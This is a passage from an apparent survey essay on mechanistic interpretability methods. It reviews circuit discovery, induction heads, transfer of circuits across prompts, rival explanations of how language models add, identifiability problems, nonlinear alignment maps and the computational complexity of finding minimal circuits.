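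Wu and colleagues then tried to turn the coset account into compact proofs for 100 networks trained on rearrangements of five objects. The guarantee was 0% every time. The account describes when a neuron's inputs cancel but leaves too much open about what happens when they don't, and a proof has to use the worst case for anything left open. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from the account based on representations either, because it treated the ReLU step as a black box.

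Their own account combines the two. Every network they examined had both patterns that the earlier researchers had found, but the earlier work had not explained how the neurons fit together. In the most common case, the network has learned five evenly spaced vectors in a four-dimensional space, and each rearrangement of the objects shuffles these vectors. Each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors has its own neuron or group of neurons. When all the pairs are present, their combined contribution depends only on how far a candidate answer is from the right one, not on the inputs x and y. If an idealised network with this symmetry is right on one input, it must therefore be right on all 14,400, so the proof can check it by running it once.

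These proofs took about a third as long as running every input and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. The account also solved the earlier work's puzzle of why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. Wu and colleagues point out that the common one needs at least 25 neurons and the rare one needs at least 100.

For roughly half the networks, however, the guarantee was 0%. Wu and colleagues found that many of these networks really did work differently, for example because some of the 25 pairs were missing. They say they understand only about half of the networks they trained. A low guarantee doesn't refute an explanation, because whoever translates the explanation into a proof may do it clumsily. In this case, though, the low guarantees led the researchers to re-examine networks they had wrongly assumed they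 understood.

### Networks trained to be easier to explain

Each of these networks does only one thing. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, researchers at OpenAI wanted complete circuits for a network that does many things, so they trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is not zero, so each neuron has few connections to trace.

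The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks that required the model to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15 with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average value. That loss corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%. On average, the circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits from an ordinary model that was equally good at predicting code. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance on the circuit's task.

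The best example is a circuit that closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later in the model uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where it determines the model's choice. The OpenAI researchers' diagram shows the whole circuit, which does the task almost perfectly. This is about as close as anyone has come to a complete account of how a language model does one task. The same neurons and attention channels have 32 other connections that the task doesn't need, so the diagram is not a complete account of what those parts do.

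Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. If this explanation is right, the model should mistake a long nested list for a short flat one, because two opening brackets among 40 tokens give the same average (0.05) as one among 20. The researchers tested this on the whole model, and it did start closing long nested lists with a single bracket. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment beforehand. Long lists even caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. An explanation that was merely convenient would be unlikely to predict such odd errors.

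The bracket explanation is still incomplete. It leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 connections between them, while the parts it describes have 283. The researchers studied only three circuits this closely, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They give only a rough outline of the third, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. They also say that fixing the rest of the model at its average is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

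Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Making a model of a given size sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. A larger model can improve both, but the researchers had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

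Researchers have tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones by training a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. These early results show that the two models share a signal, but don't establish that they share a whole circuit.

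A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), looks at single weights instead of circuits. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of the ordinary models it tested. This could eventually let researchers read a circuit from the weights without choosing a task first. They would still have to work out how the weights act together, which both early accounts of the permutation networks missed.

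## Does one circuit description hold across inputs and models?

A circuit description could be accurate for one network on one set of prompts and fail everywhere else. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) guessed optimistically that similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks, an idea researchers call universality. They had seen curve detectors in four image networks of different designs, but described this evidence as anecdotal. Two units can respond to the same pictures while detecting different things, such as fur and dogs' bodies. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that the same features connect through the same pattern of weights in each model.

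Olah and colleagues thought circuit research would survive if universality turned out to be false, but researchers would then have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. If universality were true, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features.

The evidence since then supports a weak version of the claim. Some parts recur widely, but networks differ in how they combine these parts and how much they depend on them. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds periodic patterns in how all the language models it examined represent numbers. But whether a linear boundary can separate groups of numbers in those representations depends on the training data, the architecture, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens).

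### Induction heads

The induction head is the part of a language model that recurs most reliably. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it helps the model continue with "sat":

1. In an early layer, a previous token head copies information about each word to the position after it. The position of "sat" now carries a record that "cat" came before.
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "cat" looks for a position with a record of "cat", and attends to "sat".
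3. The induction head copies "sat" to the output, which raises its logit.

An induction circuit needs two layers, because the second head looks for information that the first head writes. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads formed early in language models of every size, provided they had more than one layer. To identify the heads, they gave each model a string of random tokens twice. A head qualified if, during the repeat, it attended to the token that had followed the current token the first time and raised that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, the model can't be relying on familiar phrases, and the same description fits any pair of tokens.

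Olsson and colleagues also suggested that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, which they defined as a model predicting better as it reads more of a text. They measured this by comparing the loss on the 500th token with the loss on the 50th. The improvement appeared suddenly during training, just as the induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced the improvement. They acknowledged that they had only correlational evidence for large models.

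Other researchers use "in-context learning" to mean picking up a task from a few examples. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo", which it can't copy from the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs carry a summary of the task. To find function vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, then inserted the average into prompts with shuffled example answers. A head scored highly if this made the right answer more probable.

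The researchers tested 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. Some heads score fairly high as both induction heads and function vector heads, so they removed each kind while sparing the top heads of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little harm to few-shot learning as removing random heads, but removing function vector heads did serious damage. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

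On Olsson and colleagues' measure, by contrast, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from using one name for two phenomena.

Yin and Steinhardt also noticed that many function vector heads start out as induction heads, and speculated that models need induction heads to learn function vector heads. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested a related idea by training a billion-parameter model without rewarding it for copying. They excluded from the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted, which was 31.7% of the total. The model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than an ordinary model's.

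On 34 tasks that require more than copying, however, it scored 19.5% on average, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the examples in the prompt never included the right answer, it outscored the ordinary model by 22.1% to 15.1%. It still had some weak induction heads, so this doesn't show that a model could learn such tasks without any, and the main comparison rests on one training run of each kind. But the results count against the idea that few-shot learning depends on the sudden appearance of strong induction heads. Although induction heads are a very good template for how models continue repeated text, they are a poor one for how large models learn a task from examples.

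### Changing the prompts

A circuit found on one set of prompts can also fail on other prompts for the same task in the same model. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 versions of four tasks, varying sentence structure, difficulty or subject matter. They found a circuit for each version and tested it on the other versions. They counted a failure when the circuit did worse than the one found for the version being tested, by more than chance variation would explain.

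They compared 136 pairs of versions across GPT-2 small and two newer models with 7 and 8 billion parameters:

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Sequence completion is the task that induction heads perform, and it is the only task on which every circuit transferred both ways. Entity binding means tracking which things go together, for example when a prompt lists the object in each box and the model has to name the object in one of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first item in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

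Most pairs transferred in only one direction, possibly because the circuit for the harder version contains everything the easier version needs. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but a circuit for adding two didn't work for three. The larger circuit fits more cases but would include parts that the simpler sums don't use.

The two-names task did worst, with none of the seven pairs transferring both ways in GPT-2 small. The changes were small, such as adding a third person to the sentence or replacing the names with single letters. Nainani and colleagues (2024) also altered prompts and got a more encouraging result. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *EXP-CAM*, summarise that result as showing that networks often reuse a shared set of components while adapting the connections between them.

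These findings are compatible because Rai and colleagues' circuits are sets of connections, which can change while the heads stay the same. A list of the heads that matter to the two-names task will therefore probably hold for more prompts than a diagram of how they connect.

The number of shared connections is a poor guide to whether circuits transfer. Rai and colleagues divided the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The median was 0.45 for pairs where neither circuit transferred, 0.55 where one did and 0.54 where both did. Hanna and colleagues also found a mismatch between overlap and transfer in five language models. Circuits for different grammatical tasks had little overlap, yet they performed each other's tasks better than they performed tasks such as reasoning or recalling facts. If a circuit fails on a new version of a task, the model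 needs some different connections for that version, but these could still carry out the same steps.

### Comparing networks without explaining them

Researchers could find out whether two networks work the same way by explaining both and comparing the explanations, but this takes a lot of work. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a shortcut:

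1. Make a variant of each network by altering parts outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect how it does the task.
2. Check whether the first network's activations are at least as similar to its own variant's as to the second network's. Then do the same for the second network.
3. Repeat this n times and count the number of times, s, that the answer is yes.

Similarity here means how well a linear transformation can turn one set of activations into the other. The final score is called congruity:

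congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the networks work the same way, each should resemble the other about as closely as it resembles its own variant, so about half the answers will be yes. Ten rounds give 20 answers, so s would be about 10 and the congruity about 1. If each network always resembles its own variant more than it resembles the other network, s is 20 and the congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested the congruity score on networks with known algorithms. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks for each. Four sorted the list and two counted. Networks with the same procedure had high congruity. Pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01, so the score also seems to reflect how different two algorithms are.

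They then examined the two-names task. Other researchers had already found that GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium use the same circuit, and that models in the Pythia family consistently use a different one. Congruity scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 within GPT-2, 0.92 within Pythia and 0.13 between the two families. To learn how the largest of these Pythia models does the task, a researcher could therefore study one with a small fraction of its parameters, but studying GPT-2 small would probably be misleading.

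The shortcut still requires a circuit for each network, so that researchers know which parts they can safely alter, and any mistakes in the circuits will affect the comparison. Two of the smaller Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why.

### How language models add

Arithmetic is a harder case because researchers have proposed apparently incompatible explanations of the same models. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides these researchers into those who think models follow an algorithm and those who think they rely on rules of thumb.

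Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) defend the second view in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in four language models. A few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP neurons in the middle and later layers produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers are enough for the models to get most answers right.

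Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and others respond to even numbers or to numbers in some range. Some neurons directly raise the logits of all the answers that fit their pattern, while others pass information on to later layers. No single neuron determines the answer, but the correct answer gets the most support from the neurons combined. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

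When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on prompts that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, more than on other prompts. This is good evidence that the patterns matter. But the researchers chose the patterns by eye and assigned a neuron to a pattern if the match exceeded 60%, so the labels are approximate.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and a close relative of a third. They found that the models represent a number by its place on a line and on several circles, which together form a kind of helix:

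a → [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with a cosine and a sine for each of T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

In GPT-J, attention heads move the helices for the two numbers to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for their sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. This is the clock algorithm from modular addition, applied to ordinary sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to the most important neurons with values from a formula based on the helix, and the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real values. Like the first account of the clock, their account doesn't explain how the MLP layers combine the two numbers.

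Anthropic's researchers found a third arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path produces an estimate of around 92, while another computes the answer's last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

The three accounts have more in common than their names suggest. To see this, consider two wrong answers that the model has to avoid:

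| Account | Why 95 rather than 94? | Why 95 rather than 85? |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of heuristics | Neurons for patterns such as odd and even | Neurons for ranges of results |
| Helix | Circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, where the answers are 180°, 72° and 36° apart | The line and the circle with period 100, where they are 36° apart |
| Two paths | The last-digit path | The approximate path |

The numbers 95 and 94 are only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100, so that circle does little to separate them. On the other three circles, 95 and 85 are at the same point. All three accounts therefore have one set of parts for fine distinctions and another for coarse ones.

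Some of them may describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to even results could be taking its input from the circle with period 2, and one that responds to results in the 90s from the circle with period 100. This interpretation fits Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula, which treats each neuron's input as a sum of waves with these periods.

The two accounts disagree about the order of events. In the helix account, GPT-J first represents the sum and then produces the answer from it. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules, with no separate stage for representing the sum. Replacing the helix for 95 with the helix for 85 just before layer 19 could test this. If the later neurons depend on the helix, those for results in the 80s should become active and the model should answer 85.

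In a similar experiment, Kantamneni and Tegmark inserted a fitted helix for the correct sum into a run on a different problem and measured how much the correct answer's logit rose. At some layers the helix worked better than a general-purpose summary of the activations with three times as many dimensions. This supports the idea that GPT-J represents an intermediate sum. But the effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, and they accept that the clock could be one of several methods that models use together.

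In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that such mixtures are normal. Models keep crude heuristics alongside more principled mechanisms, they say, so researchers should ask which ones perform a particular task. On that view, it is a mistake to ask whether a whole model uses an algorithm or heuristics.

There is some evidence that models reuse these mechanisms for different kinds of problem. *A Geometric Calculator*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a model that appears to work out months by adding on circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 at once. Goodfire offers a steering experiment as causal evidence, although the experiment amplifies the circles to many times their natural size. According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that models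 solve word problems by first representing the operation abstractly and then carrying it out. A single account of how models carry out the operation might therefore cover both written sums and word problems.

A single circuit description is less likely to cover every model. Both the heuristics and the helix come from models that treat a number such as 95 as one token. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma-2-9B splits numbers into digits, so it must need extra steps to combine them. *Convergent Evolution* reports that when models learn addition from scratch, the tokenizer affects whether they develop circular representations. If an answer takes several tokens, the model has to compute sums modulo 1,000, which leads to these representations. If it takes one token, the model can use several strategies, and the representation it learns varies with the optimiser.

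### When averaging over prompts misleads

Most automated methods for finding circuits score every arrow on every prompt, average the scores and keep the highest. They return one circuit whether or not the prompts share a mechanism. To show the danger, Rai and colleagues gave one of these methods an equal mixture of addition and entity-binding prompts in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
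|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

A negative score means the circuit did worse than a baseline with everything ablated. The circuit from the mixture is mostly the other two circuits merged, since 98% of its arrows also appear in at least one of them. It does well on both tasks, so someone who saw only its scores could mistake it for a single mechanism.

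The same thing can happen within one task. Suppose head A adds 4 to the logit difference on half the prompts and nothing on the rest, while head B does the reverse. Each head contributes 2 on average, but a diagram that shows both contributing 2 describes a mechanism the model doesn't use on any prompt.

The usual tests wouldn't reveal this. A circuit of A and B contains everything the model uses, so it is perfectly faithful and complete. It is also minimal, because removing either head lowers the average from 4 to 2. The diagram correctly lists the parts the task requires, but it misdescribes how the model answers any particular prompt.

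Rai and colleagues' remedy is to group the prompts before looking for circuits. They record which connections between model components matter on each prompt, cluster prompts with similar records, and find a separate circuit for each cluster. On a mix of two-names and sequence-completion prompts in GPT-2 small, the method produced seven clusters, none of which contained prompts from both tasks.

The method was less reliable within a task. For the seven pairs of versions where neither circuit transferred, it mostly put the two versions into different clusters. The clusters' circuits clearly specialised in different versions in four of these pairs, while random grouping produced a visible division in two of the seven. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the clusters as hypotheses that still need testing.

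Averaging works well when each prompt uses roughly the same mechanism. If head A added between 3.5 and 4.5 on every prompt, "A adds about 4" would be a good template. Researchers can check whether an average is a good template by also reporting how much each part's effect varies between prompts.

Even when a model uses different parts for different prompts, a more abstract description may fit all of them. Different sums activate different neurons in the bag of heuristics, so a list of the neurons' average effects would not describe how the model computes any particular sum. But it could still be roughly true of every sum that neurons matching a pattern in the problem add support for the answers that fit that pattern.

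Averaging can also hide a rare mechanism. If a head adds 4 to the logit difference on 5% of prompts and nothing on the rest, its average effect is 0.2, and a method that keeps only the heads with the largest average effects may discard it. The circuit would then fail on those prompts. But if the model's logit difference was 4 on every prompt and the circuit matched it on the other 95%, the circuit's average faithfulness would still be 95%.

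## Can the tests single out one explanation?

Two circuits with different parts can reproduce a network's behaviour equally well. If both also pass every other test, researchers have two how-possibly models and no evidence about which one the network uses. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence and meets the criteria in use.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a very small example in which the usual criteria fail. A network has one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Nodes A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. To test a circuit, researchers fix every node outside it at 0, so an intervention on an excluded node has no effect on the circuit's output:

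| | No intervention | A set to 0 | A set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | X | X | 1 |
| Circuit of A and B | X | X | 1 |
| Circuit of A only | X | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit of B only | X | X | X |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful when nobody intervenes. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between the two one-node circuits and excludes the only circuit that matches the network in every column. Comparing the circuits with the network while setting one node at a time identifies the right one.

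### Listing every candidate

In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues looked for the same problem in trained networks. They trained very small MLPs on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, and tried to explain each network as a series of logic gates. At that size, they could list every candidate explanation and check each one against the field's existing criteria.

The researchers tried two strategies. One was to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out which logic gates its neurons act as. The other was to pick an algorithm and then search for activations that match its variables under intervention, as in causal abstraction. Neither strategy gave a unique answer at any stage. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour, and a single circuit could be read as gates in several ways. Several algorithms matched the same network, and a single algorithm could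 match it in several places. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) summarises the result as showing that a behaviour need not have a unique explanation under the field's own criteria.

The function XOR shows what such rivals can look like. It returns 1 when exactly one of its inputs, P and Q, is 1, and both of these recipes compute it:

(P or Q) and not (P and Q)

(P and not Q) or (Q and not P)

The recipes give the same outputs but respond differently to interventions. Suppose both inputs are 0, and a researcher replaces the value of the first bracket with the value it has when both inputs are 1. In the first recipe, "P or Q" becomes 1 and so does the output. In the second, "P and not Q" is 0 either way, so the output stays at 0. The same activations therefore can't match both recipes. If both recipes pass, they match different parts of the network. The network might compute XOR twice, or one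 match might be an accident.

Other competing explanations differ only in notation. A neuron that is high only when both inputs are 1 is an AND gate if "high" means 1, and the opposite gate, NAND, if "high" means 0. Reversing the convention changes the list of gates but not what is claimed about the network. A count of passing explanations is hard to interpret unless researchers first merge those that differ only in this way.

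### Two rival subcircuits

A 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong, including *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, tried to break such ties. The author trained an MLP with two hidden layers of two neurons each to compute XOR. Several subsets of its neurons gave the right answer on all four inputs, and many of these subcircuits were not contained in one another. Counting connections didn't single out one subcircuit either, because two had the same number of connections arranged differently.

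Comparing outputs on a wider range of inputs was inconclusive. With noisy inputs, subcircuit 44 seemed to follow the network's logits more closely when both inputs were near 0, but subcircuit 34 agreed with the network's final answers more often. Inputs far outside the usual range, such as 0 and 10 instead of 0 and 1, didn't separate them. When the author trained the network without noise, subcircuit 44 did better than subcircuit 47 on noisy inputs but worse on unfamiliar ones.

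The author then changed individual neurons and compared how the network and the subcircuits responded:

| Neurons changed | To normal values | To extreme values |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the subcircuit | 34 follows the network slightly better than 44 | Most subcircuits pass |
| Outside the subcircuit | 34 and 44 both pass | Every subcircuit fails |

Extreme values inside the subcircuit were probably uninformative because these neurons' response flattens out for large inputs. The failures outside the subcircuit show that the excluded neurons can affect the answer. But the network doesn't produce such extreme values on the four inputs it was meant to handle, so a subcircuit could fail this test and still describe ordinary runs correctly.

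Subcircuit 34 clearly outscored the others only when the author patched everything outside each subcircuit as a single unit. Even then, "34" specifies only which neurons to keep. The leading ways of connecting those neurons all had the same scores, so the tests didn't determine the wiring. The comparison also covers only a few subcircuits and, for the decisive scores, four inputs, so it doesn't show that patching the surroundings will usually break a tie.

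### Rivals in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can deliberately search for competing ones. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues did this by penalising overlap between circuits, and that they argue several circuits with different structures can be faithful on one task. The paper also cites one study that found that circuits for tracking entities persist through fine-tuning, and another that found that the coarse structure of circuits stays consistent across training and model size.

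Researchers can also find rival explanations without looking for them. *Certified Circuits* (2026) points out that replacing the example inputs with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. It proposes an additional requirement that circuits be guaranteed to remain stable under such changes. A stable circuit could still be wrong, but one that changes with an arbitrary choice of examples is a poor candidate for the mechanism.

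Different circuits might nevertheless carry out the same computation. Researchers found this when they varied the statistics of the inputs while keeping the task fixed, and called it phantom specialisation. *Explanation Multiplicity*, however, reports that varying seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make either way produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable, so they can't all describe the same mechanism.

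Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, so different circuits could easily score about equally well. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that the scores can also favour the wrong circuit. It edited circuits to produce pairs of equal size, and in some pairs the circuit with the better faithfulness score was worse at reproducing the intact model's behaviour.

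### When the mapping does the work

To test whether a network runs an algorithm, researchers have to decide which activations correspond to each of the algorithm's variables. They could choose individual neurons, or they could use distributed alignment search to learn a set of directions. Both choices assume that the correspondence is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens without the assumption. Their version of the test has three steps:

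1. Use a reversible function, the alignment map, to convert a layer's activations into a new list of numbers of the same length.
2. Replace the numbers assigned to one variable with their values from another input.
3. Convert the list back into activations and let the network finish its computation.

They proved that if the map can be any reversible function, one can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as with text, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables. It also assumes that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that for any given output, each layer has some setting that produces it.

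The last two assumptions explain why the result holds. If every input produces different activations, a flexible enough map can identify the input from the activations. It can then convert the swapped numbers into activations that produce the output the algorithm predicts. The map acts as a lookup table, so the match gives no evidence of how the network normally gets its answer.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. When the task was to compare two pairs of items, a flexible map gave an interchange intervention accuracy above 80% for a network with random weights. They then tried the two-names task on Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more had learned the task, but flexible maps matched the algorithm to models of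 every size. The match was perfect even for models with random weights, which have no learned mechanism for the task.

Linear maps were more informative than flexible ones. The largest of these models began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A flexible map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout training, while a linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so it may have learned part of the task too.

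There are two reasons not to apply the theorem's conclusion to every causal abstraction experiment. First, it shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. On the pairs task, every kind of map stayed near 50% for an algorithm that copies the first item, although Sutter and colleagues think a larger map would have done better. Second, their map for the two-names task had low accuracy on names that were not in its training data. A map that matched the network's own variable for the order of the names should also work for new names.

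### Dormant pathways

Linear maps can also give the right output for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) shows how this happens when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole component.

A network can copy its input x using three hidden values, (x, 0, x). It multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1 and adds the results, so the output is x. Only the third value carries x to the output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant because it is always zero.

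Suppose a researcher patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction that combines the first two values equally. The patch moves (1, 0, 1) along this direction until its position there matches that of (5, 0, 5), which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The patch seems to have carried the input across, but the third value is still 1. Along this direction, the runs differed only in the disconnected first value, and patching that difference made the dormant second value nonzero.

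Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small on the two-names task. They used distributed alignment search to find directions that carry the position of the repeated name in layer 8, then removed the part of each direction that was disconnected from later computation:

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
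| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the model prefers the other name on average. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on its disconnected part, and patching the whole layer had no useful effect. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect and fitted what Wang and colleagues had found about how the S-inhibition heads pass on positions. Makelov and colleagues therefore treat the residual stream direction as a success for the method.

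The same effect can make an edit to a model's factual knowledge succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact, which could explain the mismatch between where facts seem to be stored and where editing them works.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". (Geiger is also an author of the published version of the paper they criticise.) They point out that removing the disconnected part can make a good direction look bad. In the copying network, patching the third value alone gives the correct output of 5. Patching only the connected part of that direction gives 1.8, so the check would reject the one value that everyone agrees the network uses.

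Wu, Geiger and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. They regard a direction that switches only 4.2% of answers as a failure to find any relevant structure. The logit difference can fall sharply without changing the model's answer. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, for example, the logit difference falls by about 50% but the answer stays the same. In the experiments on factual knowledge, Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts, so Wu, Geiger and colleagues would not expect it to work on other pairs.

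These objections show that the check is unreliable and that the MLP result was a poor example. But the misleading direction in the copying network is still not a good explanation, because the second value is zero on every real input. Liu and Chen's later experiments with planted pathways also showed that distributed alignment search can select a route the model doesn't normally use, although this seems to be uncommon in ordinary models. In practice, the two sides largely agree that a direction should be learned from many examples and tested on new ones.

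### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

If researchers could always find the smallest faithful circuit, they would at least have a shared rule for choosing between candidates. But in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that finding this circuit is generally intractable for MLPs. They call a circuit sufficient if it gives the network's output when everything else is set to zero. A local circuit has to do this only on known inputs, and a global one on every possible input.

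| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find a local sufficient circuit of at most a given size | NP-complete |
| Find a global sufficient circuit of at most a given size | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, a class believed to be harder |
| Count the local sufficient circuits | #P-complete |
| Find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output on an input | NP-complete |
| Find a small set of neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard |
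| Find a local sufficient circuit and one neuron it can't do without | Solvable in polynomial time |

No known method solves NP-complete problems in time bounded by a power of the problem's size in every case, and most computer scientists think none exists. The attention heads alone in GPT-2 small form about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets, so checking them all is impractical. Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out several kinds of efficient approximation and found that limiting a network's depth doesn't remove the difficulty.

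The counting result matters for identifiability because a researcher who has found one sufficient circuit generally has no efficient way to find out how many others would have passed the same test.

Claims that a circuit is minimal therefore need care. A circuit is minimal if it contains no smaller circuit that works, so a network can have several minimal circuits of different sizes, and a minimal circuit need not have the fewest neurons of any that work. Removing neurons one at a time doesn't show that a circuit is minimal, because two neurons whose effects cancel will each look essential even if the circuit works when both are removed.

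The last row of the table describes what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit. Such a circuit is tractable to find by starting with the whole network, which gives the right output, and removing neurons one by one until none are left. If the empty network gives the wrong output, the output must change from right to wrong at some step. The circuit just before that step gives the right output and needs the neuron that is removed next. It may still contain any number of superfluous neurons.

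Adolfi and colleagues think that common automated methods, which remove components one at a time when doing so changes little, are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find minimal ones. This would help explain why Shi and colleagues could remove so many connections from published circuits. Global circuits are harder to find, which may also help explain why a circuit can look faithful on a dataset and fail outside it.

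These results concern the worst case, and trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. Researchers can still answer some useful questions, such as whether a behaviour survives the removal of any combination of neurons from a small chosen group.

### Stricter tests and simpler maps

The most direct way to reduce the number of rival explanations is to require a circuit to match the network under more interventions. This rules out every rival in the network with nodes A and B, and it identified the neurons in the XOR network, though not their connections.

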